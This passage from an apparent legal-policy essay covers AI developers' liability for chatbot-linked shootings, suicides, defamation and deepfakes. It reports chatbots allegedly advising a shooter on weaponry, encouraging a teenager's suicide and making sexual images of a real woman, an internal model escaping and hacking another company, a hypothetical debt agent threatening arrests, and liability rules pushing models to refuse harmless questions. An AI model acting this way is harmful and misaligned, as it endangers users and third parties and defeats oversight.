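California later narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a boy who had said he would kill a young child in the neighborhood, and he did so within a day. The child's parents argued that the county should have warned the police, local parents or the boy's mother. The court found that the county had no such duty, because the boy had not threatened an identifiable victim. In 1985 the legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, so overlooking a danger is no longer enough to make a therapist liable.

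The law professors quoted in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) doubt that the rule fits AI companies. Bryan Choi says a chatbot does not have a therapist's special relationship with the person using it. Chinmayi Sharma points out that therapists have licenses, training in assessing threats and strict professional standards, while AI companies do not.

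Both points are strong when no person has read the conversation. They are weaker for the June 2025 conversations if the plaintiffs are right that a specialist team read them and judged the threat credible. OpenAI could then hardly argue that it lacked the expertise to make that judgment. Even so, the plaintiffs would have to persuade a court that reviewing an account creates a relationship with its user, and they would then face the problem in *Thompson*. The logs may show whether she named the school or anyone in it.

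The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI owed a duty even without a special relationship. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find its traveling disc jockey. Two teenagers chasing him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station had no special relationship with the teenagers or the victim, but it was liable because its own broadcasts had created the danger. By that reasoning, OpenAI would owe an ordinary duty of care if ChatGPT made the attack more likely.

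The plaintiffs' case depends partly on what ChatGPT told her. According to CP24, the magazine *Mother Jones* has reported that the chatbot praised an ammunition device she had made and advised her on improving it. If the logs confirm this, the plaintiffs can argue that ChatGPT helped her. If it mostly discouraged her, they will have to rely on OpenAI's failure to call the police.

### Conversations that nobody had read

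OpenAI takes a different position in the lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University (FSU) on April 17, 2025, in which a gunman killed two people and wounded six. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused, Phoenix Ikner, plan the attack. In a motion described in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known about his plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

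"Could not have known" is a stronger claim than "did not know". OpenAI's systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge account about two months after the FSU shooting, so a lawyer for the widow will want to know whether the same systems were running in April and scored Ikner's conversations. If they flagged him and nobody looked, the company could have known. If they missed him, the dispute will be about how good the detection should have been.

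Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Kitson that current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist working out a murder from someone planning one, and that a credible threat emerges only from behavior over several sessions. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 planners and about 100,000 innocent people, so about one flagged user in a thousand would be dangerous. A flag that no one has reviewed therefore doesn't establish the high probability of harmful intent that willful blindness requires. It may still be enough for negligence if a reasonable company would have had someone read the worst-scoring conversations.

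In a suit filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company did nothing to end the conversations. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. Because the alleged flags repeatedly involved the same user, false alarms are much less of a problem here. If no employee saw the flags, the parents still face the question of whether a company knows what only its software has recorded, as with the lender's unopened dashboard.

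OpenAI also invokes free speech in the FSU case. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's response that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. Her best precedent is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a murderer had followed a publisher's manual for contract killers. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the victims' families from suing the publisher for aiding and abetting. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. No AI developer will concede that, so the widow has to overcome OpenAI's denial of intent.

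### Florida's criminal investigation and civil suit

On April 21, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the FSU shooting. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". It cites a Florida rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it.

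OpenAI told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers available across the internet and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", according to Schneider (2026), in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*. The company also said it had volunteered information to the police.

Uthmeier's remark does not address intent, the hardest element to prove. Florida's standard jury instruction requires that the helper had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". A human adviser who answered Ikner's questions without wanting anyone to die would not meet that requirement, and calling ChatGPT a person would not establish the intent. Prosecutors would need an employee whose intent they could attribute to OpenAI. With hundreds of millions of users, the company can reply, as Twitter did in *Taamneh*, that it treated this user like all the others.

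The subpoena suggests that prosecutors are looking for people who made decisions. They requested every version of OpenAI's policies on users' threats and on reporting crimes, with the date of each change, and charts of its managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. The published list does not include test results or warnings from staff, which would be more useful evidence of recklessness. A charge based on extreme carelessness would fit the facts better than one that requires proof that someone wanted the murders to happen, though prosecutors would still have to show that someone knowingly ignored a grave danger.

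The state's civil suit, filed on June 1, is much more likely to avoid the problem of intent. It accuses OpenAI and Altman of failing to warn that ChatGPT could be dangerous and of marketing it as safe, including for children. Bond describes it as the first suit by a state against the company. Because the claim concerns what OpenAI told the public, knowledge of the general risk is relevant even if nobody knew about Ikner. Under Florida's consumer-protection statute, a practice can be deceptive without intent to deceive, and the state can seek penalties for a "willful" violation if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

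That definition makes ignorance a poor defense, but the state still has to identify statements that would mislead a reasonable consumer. General assurances about caring about safety may be too vague. A specific claim, such as that ChatGPT refuses to help plan violence, would be easier to compare with internal test results. In September Uthmeier asked for an order restricting OpenAI's future work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

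### Knowing that a model makes mistakes

The clearest ruling on what a developer must know comes from a defamation case. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered guns, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit from a web link. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open links, then produced a summary accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

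In American law, a public figure suing for defamation must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. The proof must be clear and convincing. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, Walters pointed out that OpenAI knew ChatGPT sometimes invents facts. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025, reasoning that knowing a system can make mistakes is different from knowing, or seriously suspecting, that a particular statement is false.

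OpenAI's general knowledge that its model gave false answers did not help Walters, because actual malice concerns the defendant's belief about the statement in dispute, and nobody at OpenAI had seen the statement about him. Courts made the rule for newspapers, where at least the reporter has read the article. Under the same rule, a chatbot's developer will almost never have actual malice when a false answer first appears, however often its model produces them.

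Walters also lost under the ordinary negligence standard, where OpenAI's general knowledge should have helped him. Cason found no evidence that OpenAI had failed to act as a reasonable developer would, and noted its work on reducing errors and its many warnings to users. A plaintiff in his position needs to identify a precaution that the company neglected, such as a filter that blocks unsupported accusations of crime against named people. Cason also held that Riehl, who had seen the warnings and doubted the answer, could not reasonably have taken it as fact, and that Walters had suffered no damage. Because the ruling rests on several independent grounds, it is not the best test of any one of them, and courts in other states need not follow it.

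A complaint to the company can help a plaintiff argue that it knew about a specific false claim. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025, saying its chatbot kept linking him to the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, months after he had told the company this was false. At trial, he could have argued that Meta knew its chatbot was making this accusation against him, but the company settled that summer, so no court decided the point.

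### Harm from a feature the company built

Two days after the *Walters* decision, a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia sue over a chatbot without showing that anyone at the company that made it had read her son's conversations. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14, after months of intimate exchanges with characters on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional personalities. Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google.

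In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its design rather than from ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and characters that presented themselves as real people. Conway declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk, which is enough for a duty of care under Florida law. That reasoning resembles *Weirum* more than *Tarasoff*, and the FSU widow can use it against OpenAI's argument that it had no duty. However, it is easier to blame an app that draws a child into a relationship than one that answers questions.

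Knowledge still mattered for Google, which did not run Character.AI. Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting, and Conway allowed the claim because the complaint plausibly alleged that Google knew the product was dangerous and substantially assisted Character.AI. The founders had developed similar technology at Google, which also supplied computing services. The alleged knowledge was about the product rather than Sewell, and is much easier to prove than the knowledge of a specific wrong that the Supreme Court looked for in *Taamneh*. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

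Other judges may not go as far, and some early wins for plaintiffs mean little. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a man killing his mother and himself. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he was deciding whether related state proceedings made the federal case unnecessary. He did not rule on whether a chatbot can be a defective product.

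Plaintiffs now often plead a design claim alongside one based on knowledge. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that the first Tumbler Ridge families to sue in California also allege that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous. CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* describes a suit filed in British Columbia, which claims both that OpenAI "had specific knowledge" of the shooter's planning and that ChatGPT's design risked making users psychologically dependent. The design claim would still stand if it turned out that the investigators never called the threat credible.

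*St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings* relies even more on design. In late December 2025, the social network X added a button that let users have Grok, xAI's chatbot, edit other people's photographs. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued in January 2026, alleging that Grok had turned pictures of her into sexual images at users' request. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) notes that she sued only Grok's creator, not the users. Most of her claims, including defective design, failure to warn and negligence, do not require intent. Others, such as intentional infliction of emotional distress, require intent or recklessness. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, where it says its terms of service required her to bring the case.

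xAI can say that its users chose the pictures and wrote the requests. The answer is that a tool for editing strangers' photographs needs protection against an obvious misuse, and that Grok itself made the images. In mid-January, X said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Federal evidence rules would not let St. Clair use that change to prove that the original design was defective, but she could use it to show that a fix was possible if xAI disputed that.

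By her account, Grok kept producing the images after she complained. She has to rely on the software's design and on how predictable the misuse was for images made before the complaint, but for later ones she can argue that xAI knew the victim, the conduct and the feature responsible. That argument also makes her claim of intentional or reckless harm more plausible. xAI's records of when the complaint arrived, who read it and how long the feature stayed on would then matter more than the software's design.

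## Negligence and product liability: liability without proof of intent

St. Clair can try to prove that xAI knew about the images Grok kept producing after she complained, but her negligence and design claims don't need that proof. In a negligence case, jurors compare what the defendant did with what a reasonable company would have done, and in a product case they mostly examine the product. A company therefore gains much less by arranging its work so that nobody knows anything. Plaintiffs still have a lot to prove, and those whose only harm is financial often lose before a jury hears how careless the defendant was.

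### What a reasonable company would have found out

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) sets out the elements of a negligence claim. The defendant must have owed the plaintiff a duty of care and breached it by taking less than reasonable care. The breach must have caused an injury that the plaintiff would not otherwise have suffered. The injury must also fall within the scope of the defendant's liability, which lawyers often call proximate cause. An adult who hands a child a loaded gun is liable if the child shoots somebody, but not if the child drops the gun on somebody's toe, because the risk of a shooting is what made handing over the gun careless. The injury must also be of a kind that negligence law compensates, chiefly bodily harm and damage to property.

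Ignorance of a defect has been a weak defense for manufacturers since at least *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). Donald MacPherson was thrown from his car when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and sold the car to a dealer, and nobody proved that it knew of the defect. Under the older rule, a manufacturer usually owed a duty only to its own customer. New York's highest court held that Buick owed one to the people who would foreseeably use the car, and that it should have inspected the wheel. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, credits the case with opening the era of negligence liability for manufacturers.

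Choi applies the same reasoning to AI. Courts would expect both an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert to know what a reasonable AI engineer knows, so ignorance of a common technique is no excuse. Neither has to use new research that few engineers have adopted, so a company can still defend itself by showing that no reasonable test at the time would have revealed the danger. The lender could not use this defense for the 40 complaints, which a clerk could have read in an hour.

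Rane points out in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that AI systems fail in ways people don't expect, so what anyone can foresee depends largely on how hard the maker has looked for failures. A court that considered only what the company actually foresaw would let it choose its own standard of care by deciding how much to test. The reasonable-company standard avoids this, although jurors may need an expert to tell them what the missing test would have found.

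### Care above the industry's custom

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* met a gale off the New Jersey coast and lost two barges of coal. Other tugs had heard the weather forecast by radio and taken shelter. These two carried only their masters' private radio sets, which did not work, and the owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners liable anyway. Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

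Custom is still good evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) rely on the case to argue that voluntary AI standards, such as the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, already carry legal force. That claim is a little too strong because, as Choi notes, the framework leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment", so a plaintiff would struggle to show that a developer had fallen short of it.

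The case also bears on a more basic objection from Kevin Frazier, a law fellow who thinks it premature to rely on tort law while the norms of AI are still forming. Weil (2025) responds to him in *The Case for AI Liability*. Radio on tugs was new in 1928, and Hand didn't wait for the industry to agree on its use. But he could see that a receiver was cheap and reliable, whereas many AI precautions are neither.

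### What a precaution is worth

Hand later expressed the comparison as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an unattended barge broke loose in New York harbor and sank, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone aboard. Hand called the burden of the precaution B, the probability of the accident P and the size of the loss L. A defendant who doesn't take the precaution is careless if B is less than P times L. Jurors seldom hear the formula, but AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* lists much the same considerations in its account of reasonable care.

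Suppose software could have reviewed the lender's calls for $0.10 each, and each call carried a 2% chance of costing a borrower $500. The expected harm was $10 a call, a hundred times the cost of review. Over 100,000 calls, the lender saved $10,000 by skipping review and exposed borrowers to an expected loss of $1 million.

That comparison assumes that review would have prevented every threat. Review would have been worth $5 a call if it prevented half of them, and $0.50 if it prevented 5%. It would have cost more than it saved only if it prevented less than 1%. The lender would also dispute the $500, because a borrower who pays under threat may have owed the money. If her true loss was a $50 overdraft fee, the expected harm is $1 a call, and review has to prevent at least 10% of the threats to cover its cost.

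A stronger precaution should be judged by comparing its extra cost with the extra harm it would prevent. If software stops 80% of the threats and a human listener would stop 95% at $3 a call, using the listener instead costs an extra $2.90 per call and prevents another $1.50 of harm. On the original figures, a lender that used only the software was not careless.

The lender can't defend itself by saying it had no estimate of P, because getting one was itself a cheap precaution. Reviewing 200 calls would have cost $20 and, if the threats were spread evenly across calls, would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one threat (1 − 0.98^200).

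### Whether the precaution would have worked

A lender can be plainly careless and still defeat every borrower's claim on causation. Suppose review would have cost $0.10 a call, been worth $4 a call, and stopped 40% of the threats. It would have spared 800 of the 2,000 threatened borrowers, but each borrower has only a 40% chance of being one of them. That falls short of the ordinary standard of proof, so all 2,000 could lose. If review would have stopped 60% of the threats, all 2,000 could win, although 800 of them would have heard the threat anyway. A borrower could do better with evidence about her own call, such as a recording in which the agent used a word that the software would have caught, but the lender kept no recordings.

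Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks this problem will defeat many claims against AI developers. A victim who proves that a developer tested too little must also prove that more testing would have changed the model or stopped its release, and nobody can trace the causes of a model's behavior well enough to prove that. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the proof of causation when carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors at a naval hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her lawyers had no direct proof that the excess dose, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, the court may infer that the act caused it.

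Calabresi's version favors plaintiffs, and other judges may not follow it. It also works best when nobody can quantify the precaution's effect. A lender with a credible estimate of 40% would have a good argument against the inference.

### When someone else commits the crime

When a company is careless, someone else often acts before the harm occurs. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, another person's crime does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant careless. A locksmith who leaves a customer's labeled keys on a park bench, for example, can be liable for a burglary committed with them. Judges once tended to hold that a later crime broke the chain of causation.

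In 2001 Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died after inhaling anthrax that someone had mailed. His widow alleged that the anthrax came from an army laboratory. Florida's Supreme Court held in *United States v. Stevens* (2008) that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty of reasonable care to prevent its theft. Courts have imposed much lighter duties on ordinary sellers. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check whether customers hold valid licenses. Some buyers will foreseeably drive badly, but selling cars is normal and useful, and judges don't want juries second-guessing every sale.

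A developer that let thieves copy a model capable of designing pathogens would be in a similar position to the laboratory. At the other extreme, Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and empties somebody's crypto wallet. Most misuse claims will fall between these two cases, and courts will have to consider how unusual the danger was, what the developer could have learned about the user, and how burdensome a check would have been.

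Kierans and colleagues would hold developers liable for misuse more broadly, by analogy with nuclear operators, who are liable for harm caused by third parties when their security is inadequate. But American nuclear liability depends heavily on a statute that also caps what operators pay, so it is more useful as a model for legislators than as precedent for judges.

Developers may also argue that nobody could have foreseen the malicious prompts that hijacked a model. Choi replies that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger. He thinks the argument is stronger when a third party retrained the model until it behaved quite differently. He is least persuaded by the claim that the AI system itself broke the chain of causation, because the developer released something volatile without proper controls and needed to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the precise accident.

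When the intermediary is careless rather than criminal, jurors can divide the blame. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a Florida junction while its driver was reaching for his phone, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. Tesla argued that the driver should have been watching the road. In August 2025 the jurors put two-thirds of the blame on him, although Rane writes that they found Tesla's argument unconvincing. The driver's fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed but did not excuse the company, and the jurors added $200 million in punitive damages.

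### Selling access to the wrong customer

Under negligent entrustment, a person can be liable for giving something dangerous to someone unfit to use it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. The rule can apply to sellers too. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court held that a store could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. She didn't have to prove that anyone at the store wanted the shooting, so her claim was easier to prove than one for aiding and abetting.

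The *Restatement (Second)* has two versions of the rule, and the difference matters to a company that avoids learning about its customers. Section 390 covers a supplier who knows "or has reason to know" that the recipient is likely to use the thing dangerously. A supplier has reason to know something if the facts he already has point to it, and he need not look for more. Section 308 covers a person who lets someone else use a thing while keeping control of it. It applies if he "should know" of the danger, which can require some inquiry.

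Hosted access to an AI model fits section 308 better, because the developer keeps running the model and can end the customer's access. Section 308 would not cover a customer who has downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Judges may still be reluctant to treat a subscription as a thing that one person entrusts to another.

A voice-cloning company that reopened an account it had closed for fraud would have trouble defending itself under either section. OpenAI might too, if the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs show that it should have recognized the banned user's second account. The developer in the phone-agent case had no information about the lender, whereas a software firm that had received a recording of a threat would have plenty. But plaintiffs mostly use these rules for physical injuries, so the rules would help a defrauded or frightened borrower less than a shooting victim.

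### Defective products

Lawyers distinguish manufacturing defects, where one item comes out wrong, from design defects, which every item shares, and from inadequate warnings. An AI model's faults usually exist in every copy, so most claims concern design or warnings.

Courts test a design in two main ways. Some consider whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh the design's risks and benefits, usually against a safer alternative. Since the American Law Institute adopted the second approach in 1998, design claims have looked much more like negligence. Dean Ball acknowledges this in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, correcting his earlier account.

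Under California's standard jury instruction, once the plaintiff proves that the design was a substantial factor in her harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A company that ran no tests and kept no logs would have little evidence to offer. For plaintiffs facing such a company, this shift in the burden of proof may matter more than whether the claim is called "strict liability".

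Someone suing the software firm over the phone agent could argue that a one-line instruction forbidding any mention of arrest would have been a safer design. A claim against the developer would be harder to make. As Ramakrishnan explains, a model's behavior is discovered in training more than it is designed, so the real complaint may be that the developer tested too little, and a jury instruction about "alternative designs" could be confusing. The developer could also argue that the model is a component, since the maker of a sound part is generally not liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product. But the developer's own finding of threats in 3% of simulated calls would make the model look less sound.

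A failure-to-warn claim covers dangers that the company knew or should have known about. The borrowers would never have seen the developer's documents, but a supplier can often meet its duty by warning a business customer that it reasonably trusts to act on the warning. A 3% figure on page 180 of a technical report might not be an adequate warning. Many courts presume that people would have heeded a proper warning, which helps plaintiffs prove causation. The lender ignored the complaints it received, which might rebut that presumption.

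Product liability applies only if an AI system counts as a product. The judge in *Garcia* accepted that it does for design claims, and a Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's app as a product in 2025. In the social media litigation, a California state judge refused to apply product law in 2023 but allowed negligence claims. A month later, a federal judge in California handling parallel cases applied product law to some platform features. Ramakrishnan finds no state court that has clearly settled the question for software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software.

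American defendants may also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of other people's content. Choi reports substantial doubts that it covers answers an AI system writes itself. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit refused to apply section 230 to a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because the parents suing over a fatal car crash had challenged the filter's design.

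Product liability also requires a sale or some other commercial distribution. It therefore doesn't cover a developer whose weights are stolen, or one that lends a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking the tester's staff. It probably doesn't cover weights that a developer gives away without a commercial motive. It doesn't cover internal use either. Ramakrishnan imagines a company using an unreleased model as its own sales agent. The model encourages a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. In a real case, a developer's internal model escaped and hacked into another company.

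Negligence covers all of these cases if the risk was foreseeable. Extending product law to them would have awkward results. Everyone in a commercial chain of distribution can be liable for a defect, so if free releases counted, a hobbyist who put a downloaded model into a free app could be liable alongside the company that trained it. Under any rule, open weights also make it harder to trace harm to a model. A hosted service can log who used its model and how, but the victim of a cyberattack may never be able to show which downloaded model the attacker used.

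### When the victim lost only money

If the phone agent had told a diabetic borrower to pay the lender before buying insulin, and she had ended up in the hospital, she could sue for negligence. A borrower who lost $500 or a week's sleep usually can't, however careless the companies were. Product liability law also generally excludes purely economic loss.

Even the lender, which has a contract with the borrowers, may not owe them a duty of care. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), a homeowner accused his bank of mishandling his request for easier loan terms. California's Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim because his losses were purely economic and arose from the contract. False threats of arrest are more serious than mishandling a loan request, but the debt-collection statutes that prohibit them usually don't apply to the developer.

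Ramakrishnan illustrates a gap in negligence law with a famous stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and starts making plausible remarks about the market. People who lose money by trusting the parrot can't sue the trader for negligence. Existing doctrine would treat a developer the same way if its AI agent defrauded a stranger.

Ramakrishnan prefers a duty of care that is wider than an employer rule but still limited. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a human did them. A general duty to prevent financial loss would be far too wide, since it would cover a teacher whose student later used his programming skills for fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that leading developers have already promised governments to guard against such behavior by agents, and that they made the agent rather than hiring it.

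His best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court let victims of a banker's fraud sue his employer for negligent supervision, even though they had lost only money. The majority emphasized that the bank knew or should have known that he was likely to commit fraud. That reasoning would support the borrowers' claim against the developer, because its test had already found threats. It would help less against a developer whose reasonable tests had found nothing.

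### Which rule should govern

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule but make carelessness easier to prove. He starts from res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), an inference used in an 1863 case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and hit a man walking past. The man didn't have to show what went wrong, because barrels seldom fall out of windows unless somebody is careless. Ramakrishnan would let a jury draw the same inference when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide or by doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

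A recording of one arrest threat might then be enough to get a borrower's case to a jury, if the court also accepted the new duty. She would still have to show which of the three companies had been careless, unless the court followed *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). In that case, a patient woke from an appendectomy with an injured shoulder, and California's Supreme Court let him use the inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him, so each had to explain their conduct. If a court treated the developer, the software firm and the lender the same way, any of them without records would find it harder to avoid liability. But judges have mostly limited the rule to medical cases.

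The inference also gets weaker as the number of users grows. A model that goes badly wrong once in ten million conversations will do so about 100 times in a billion, even though its developer may have been very careful. Under the milder version, jurors could still find for that developer.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil would hold developers of the most dangerous AI systems liable even if they took reasonable care, comparing frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which carry strict liability. Ramakrishnan objects that courts apply this rule to people who use dangerous things, rarely to those who sell them, and that it excludes activities in common use, which AI development may soon be. Strict liability could also make models less helpful. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused accurate information about safe doses of a medicine might train its model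 to refuse such questions. Weil would reward AI's wider benefits with subsidies, but a general subsidy wouldn't reduce the developer's potential liability for answering those questions.

Weil's rule is aimed at disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a release carried a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $10 million. If it also carried a 1% chance of a smaller accident of the same kind, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened to make the company bear that $10 million in advance. Weil concedes that companies might learn to prevent only the small accidents, which act as warnings, so he would make the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks move together.

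The U.S. Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages more than nine times compensatory damages will rarely be constitutional. States also generally reserve punitive damages for malice or conscious disregard of a risk, so without new legislation the plaintiff would again have to prove a state of mind. Weil's rule would do little for the borrowers, because collecting debts by phone isn't abnormally dangerous.

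Others would choose the rule by the type of harm. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect different uses of AI to need different rules. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would impose strict liability for some physical injuries but not for losses from AI financial advice, because a market fall hits every customer at once and no insurer could cover it.

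Like Ramakrishnan, Choi prefers negligence, but his reason is that it puts the people who build AI systems under scrutiny, while product claims let them shift attention to the machine. He suggests that the standard for doctors may suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonable care. A doctor usually avoids liability if she follows an established practice, even one that many colleagues reject. This standard would give a young field room to experiment, but it would also abandon *The T.J. Hooper*. If no builder of collection agents tested them with aggressive targets, the software firm could defend its failure to test as customary. Choi would still allow liability for obviously unacceptable practices, so the firm could be liable if a court saw its failure to test as one.

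Ball doubts that tort law should play this role. In Hyperdimensional he writes that the evidence suggests judges and juries are not well suited to increasingly technical decisions, and he worries that liability could halt the growth that software has driven. Ramakrishnan responds to the first point that a jury can judge a company by its policies, release decisions and accident rates without understanding the inside of a model, just as it can judge a careless driver without understanding neuroscience. Most jurors could conclude without an engineer's help that the lender should have read its mail.

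Ball considers two compromises, in which developers either accept a regulator in exchange for limits on their liability or earn protection by following published best practices. The second has the same weakness as Choi's customary standard if companies write the practices themselves. In his more novel idea, AI systems would negotiate a contract for each commercial use, with generous terms for a florist and stricter ones for a hospital, and developers would be shielded from tort claims in return. He concedes that such contracts would not cover catastrophes.

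A reader replied that the central question is what a careless developer owes an injured stranger who has no contract with it. Ball had suggested that the contracts could provide compensation for third parties and that lawmakers could set minimum terms. In the phone-agent case, compensation for borrowers would depend almost entirely on those minimum terms, because borrowers would have no say in the contract between the lender and its suppliers.

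## Whether liability rewards companies that do not look

A lender that reads its mail, tests its phone agent and keeps its recordings gives borrowers most of the evidence they need against it, while a lender that does none of this may escape liability under every rule that requires knowledge. Critics suspect that such rules encourage companies not to look. Economists and psychologists have tested a related suspicion about individuals. They paid people to make choices that could hurt a stranger, and gave some of them a way to avoid finding out whether their choice would do so.

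### The option not to know

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), by Kuang, Dana and Weber, reports a much-copied experiment in which one person in each pair chose between two payments. Option A paid the chooser $6 and a stranger $1, while option B paid them $5 each, and 74% chose B. In another version, a coin flip decided whether the stranger's two payments were swapped, which would make A better for both people. The chooser could find out for free by clicking a button, but about half didn't. When the payments had not been swapped, only 37% chose B.

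Clicking takes a little effort, so some people may have skipped it out of laziness. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that hid them. Of the choosers, 53% opened the folder that hid the payments, and fair choices fell from 78% to 22%. The experimenters could not tell who had chosen what, so fear of their disapproval is an unlikely explanation. But only 27 of the 54 students were choosers, so each percentage is based on few people.

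*Ignorance by choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues covering 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided information they could easily have obtained. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. The evidence fits the idea that people want an excuse to protect their self-image. The effect depends on the setting, though. In an experiment by Lind and colleagues, 78% of choosers looked at the hidden payments, and hiding them made no significant difference to how selfishly people behaved.

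In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers use "moral wiggle room" for quite different things. They suggest that it should mean circumstances that make a person's intentions difficult to infer, which is close to what makes a company's intent deniable. They also distinguish between fear of what others will think, a belief that the norms have changed, and guilt. This matters to lawmakers because better record-keeping could discourage people who fear exposure, but would do less about people who are hiding the truth from themselves.

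Most of these players would not be willfully blind in the legal sense, because each had a 50% chance of harming the stranger, well short of the "high probability" that *Global-Tech* requires.

### Handing over the decision

People can also distance themselves from a selfish choice by getting someone else to make it. In three experiments in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), people either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing.

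*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured who gets the blame when a decision can be delegated. The experiment put students in Zurich into groups of four, with 20 points to divide. One member, the decider, could choose the split or leave the choice to another member, the delegate. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, and an unfair one gave the decider and the delegate 9 each and the other two members 1 each. One of those two could then give up a point to deduct up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

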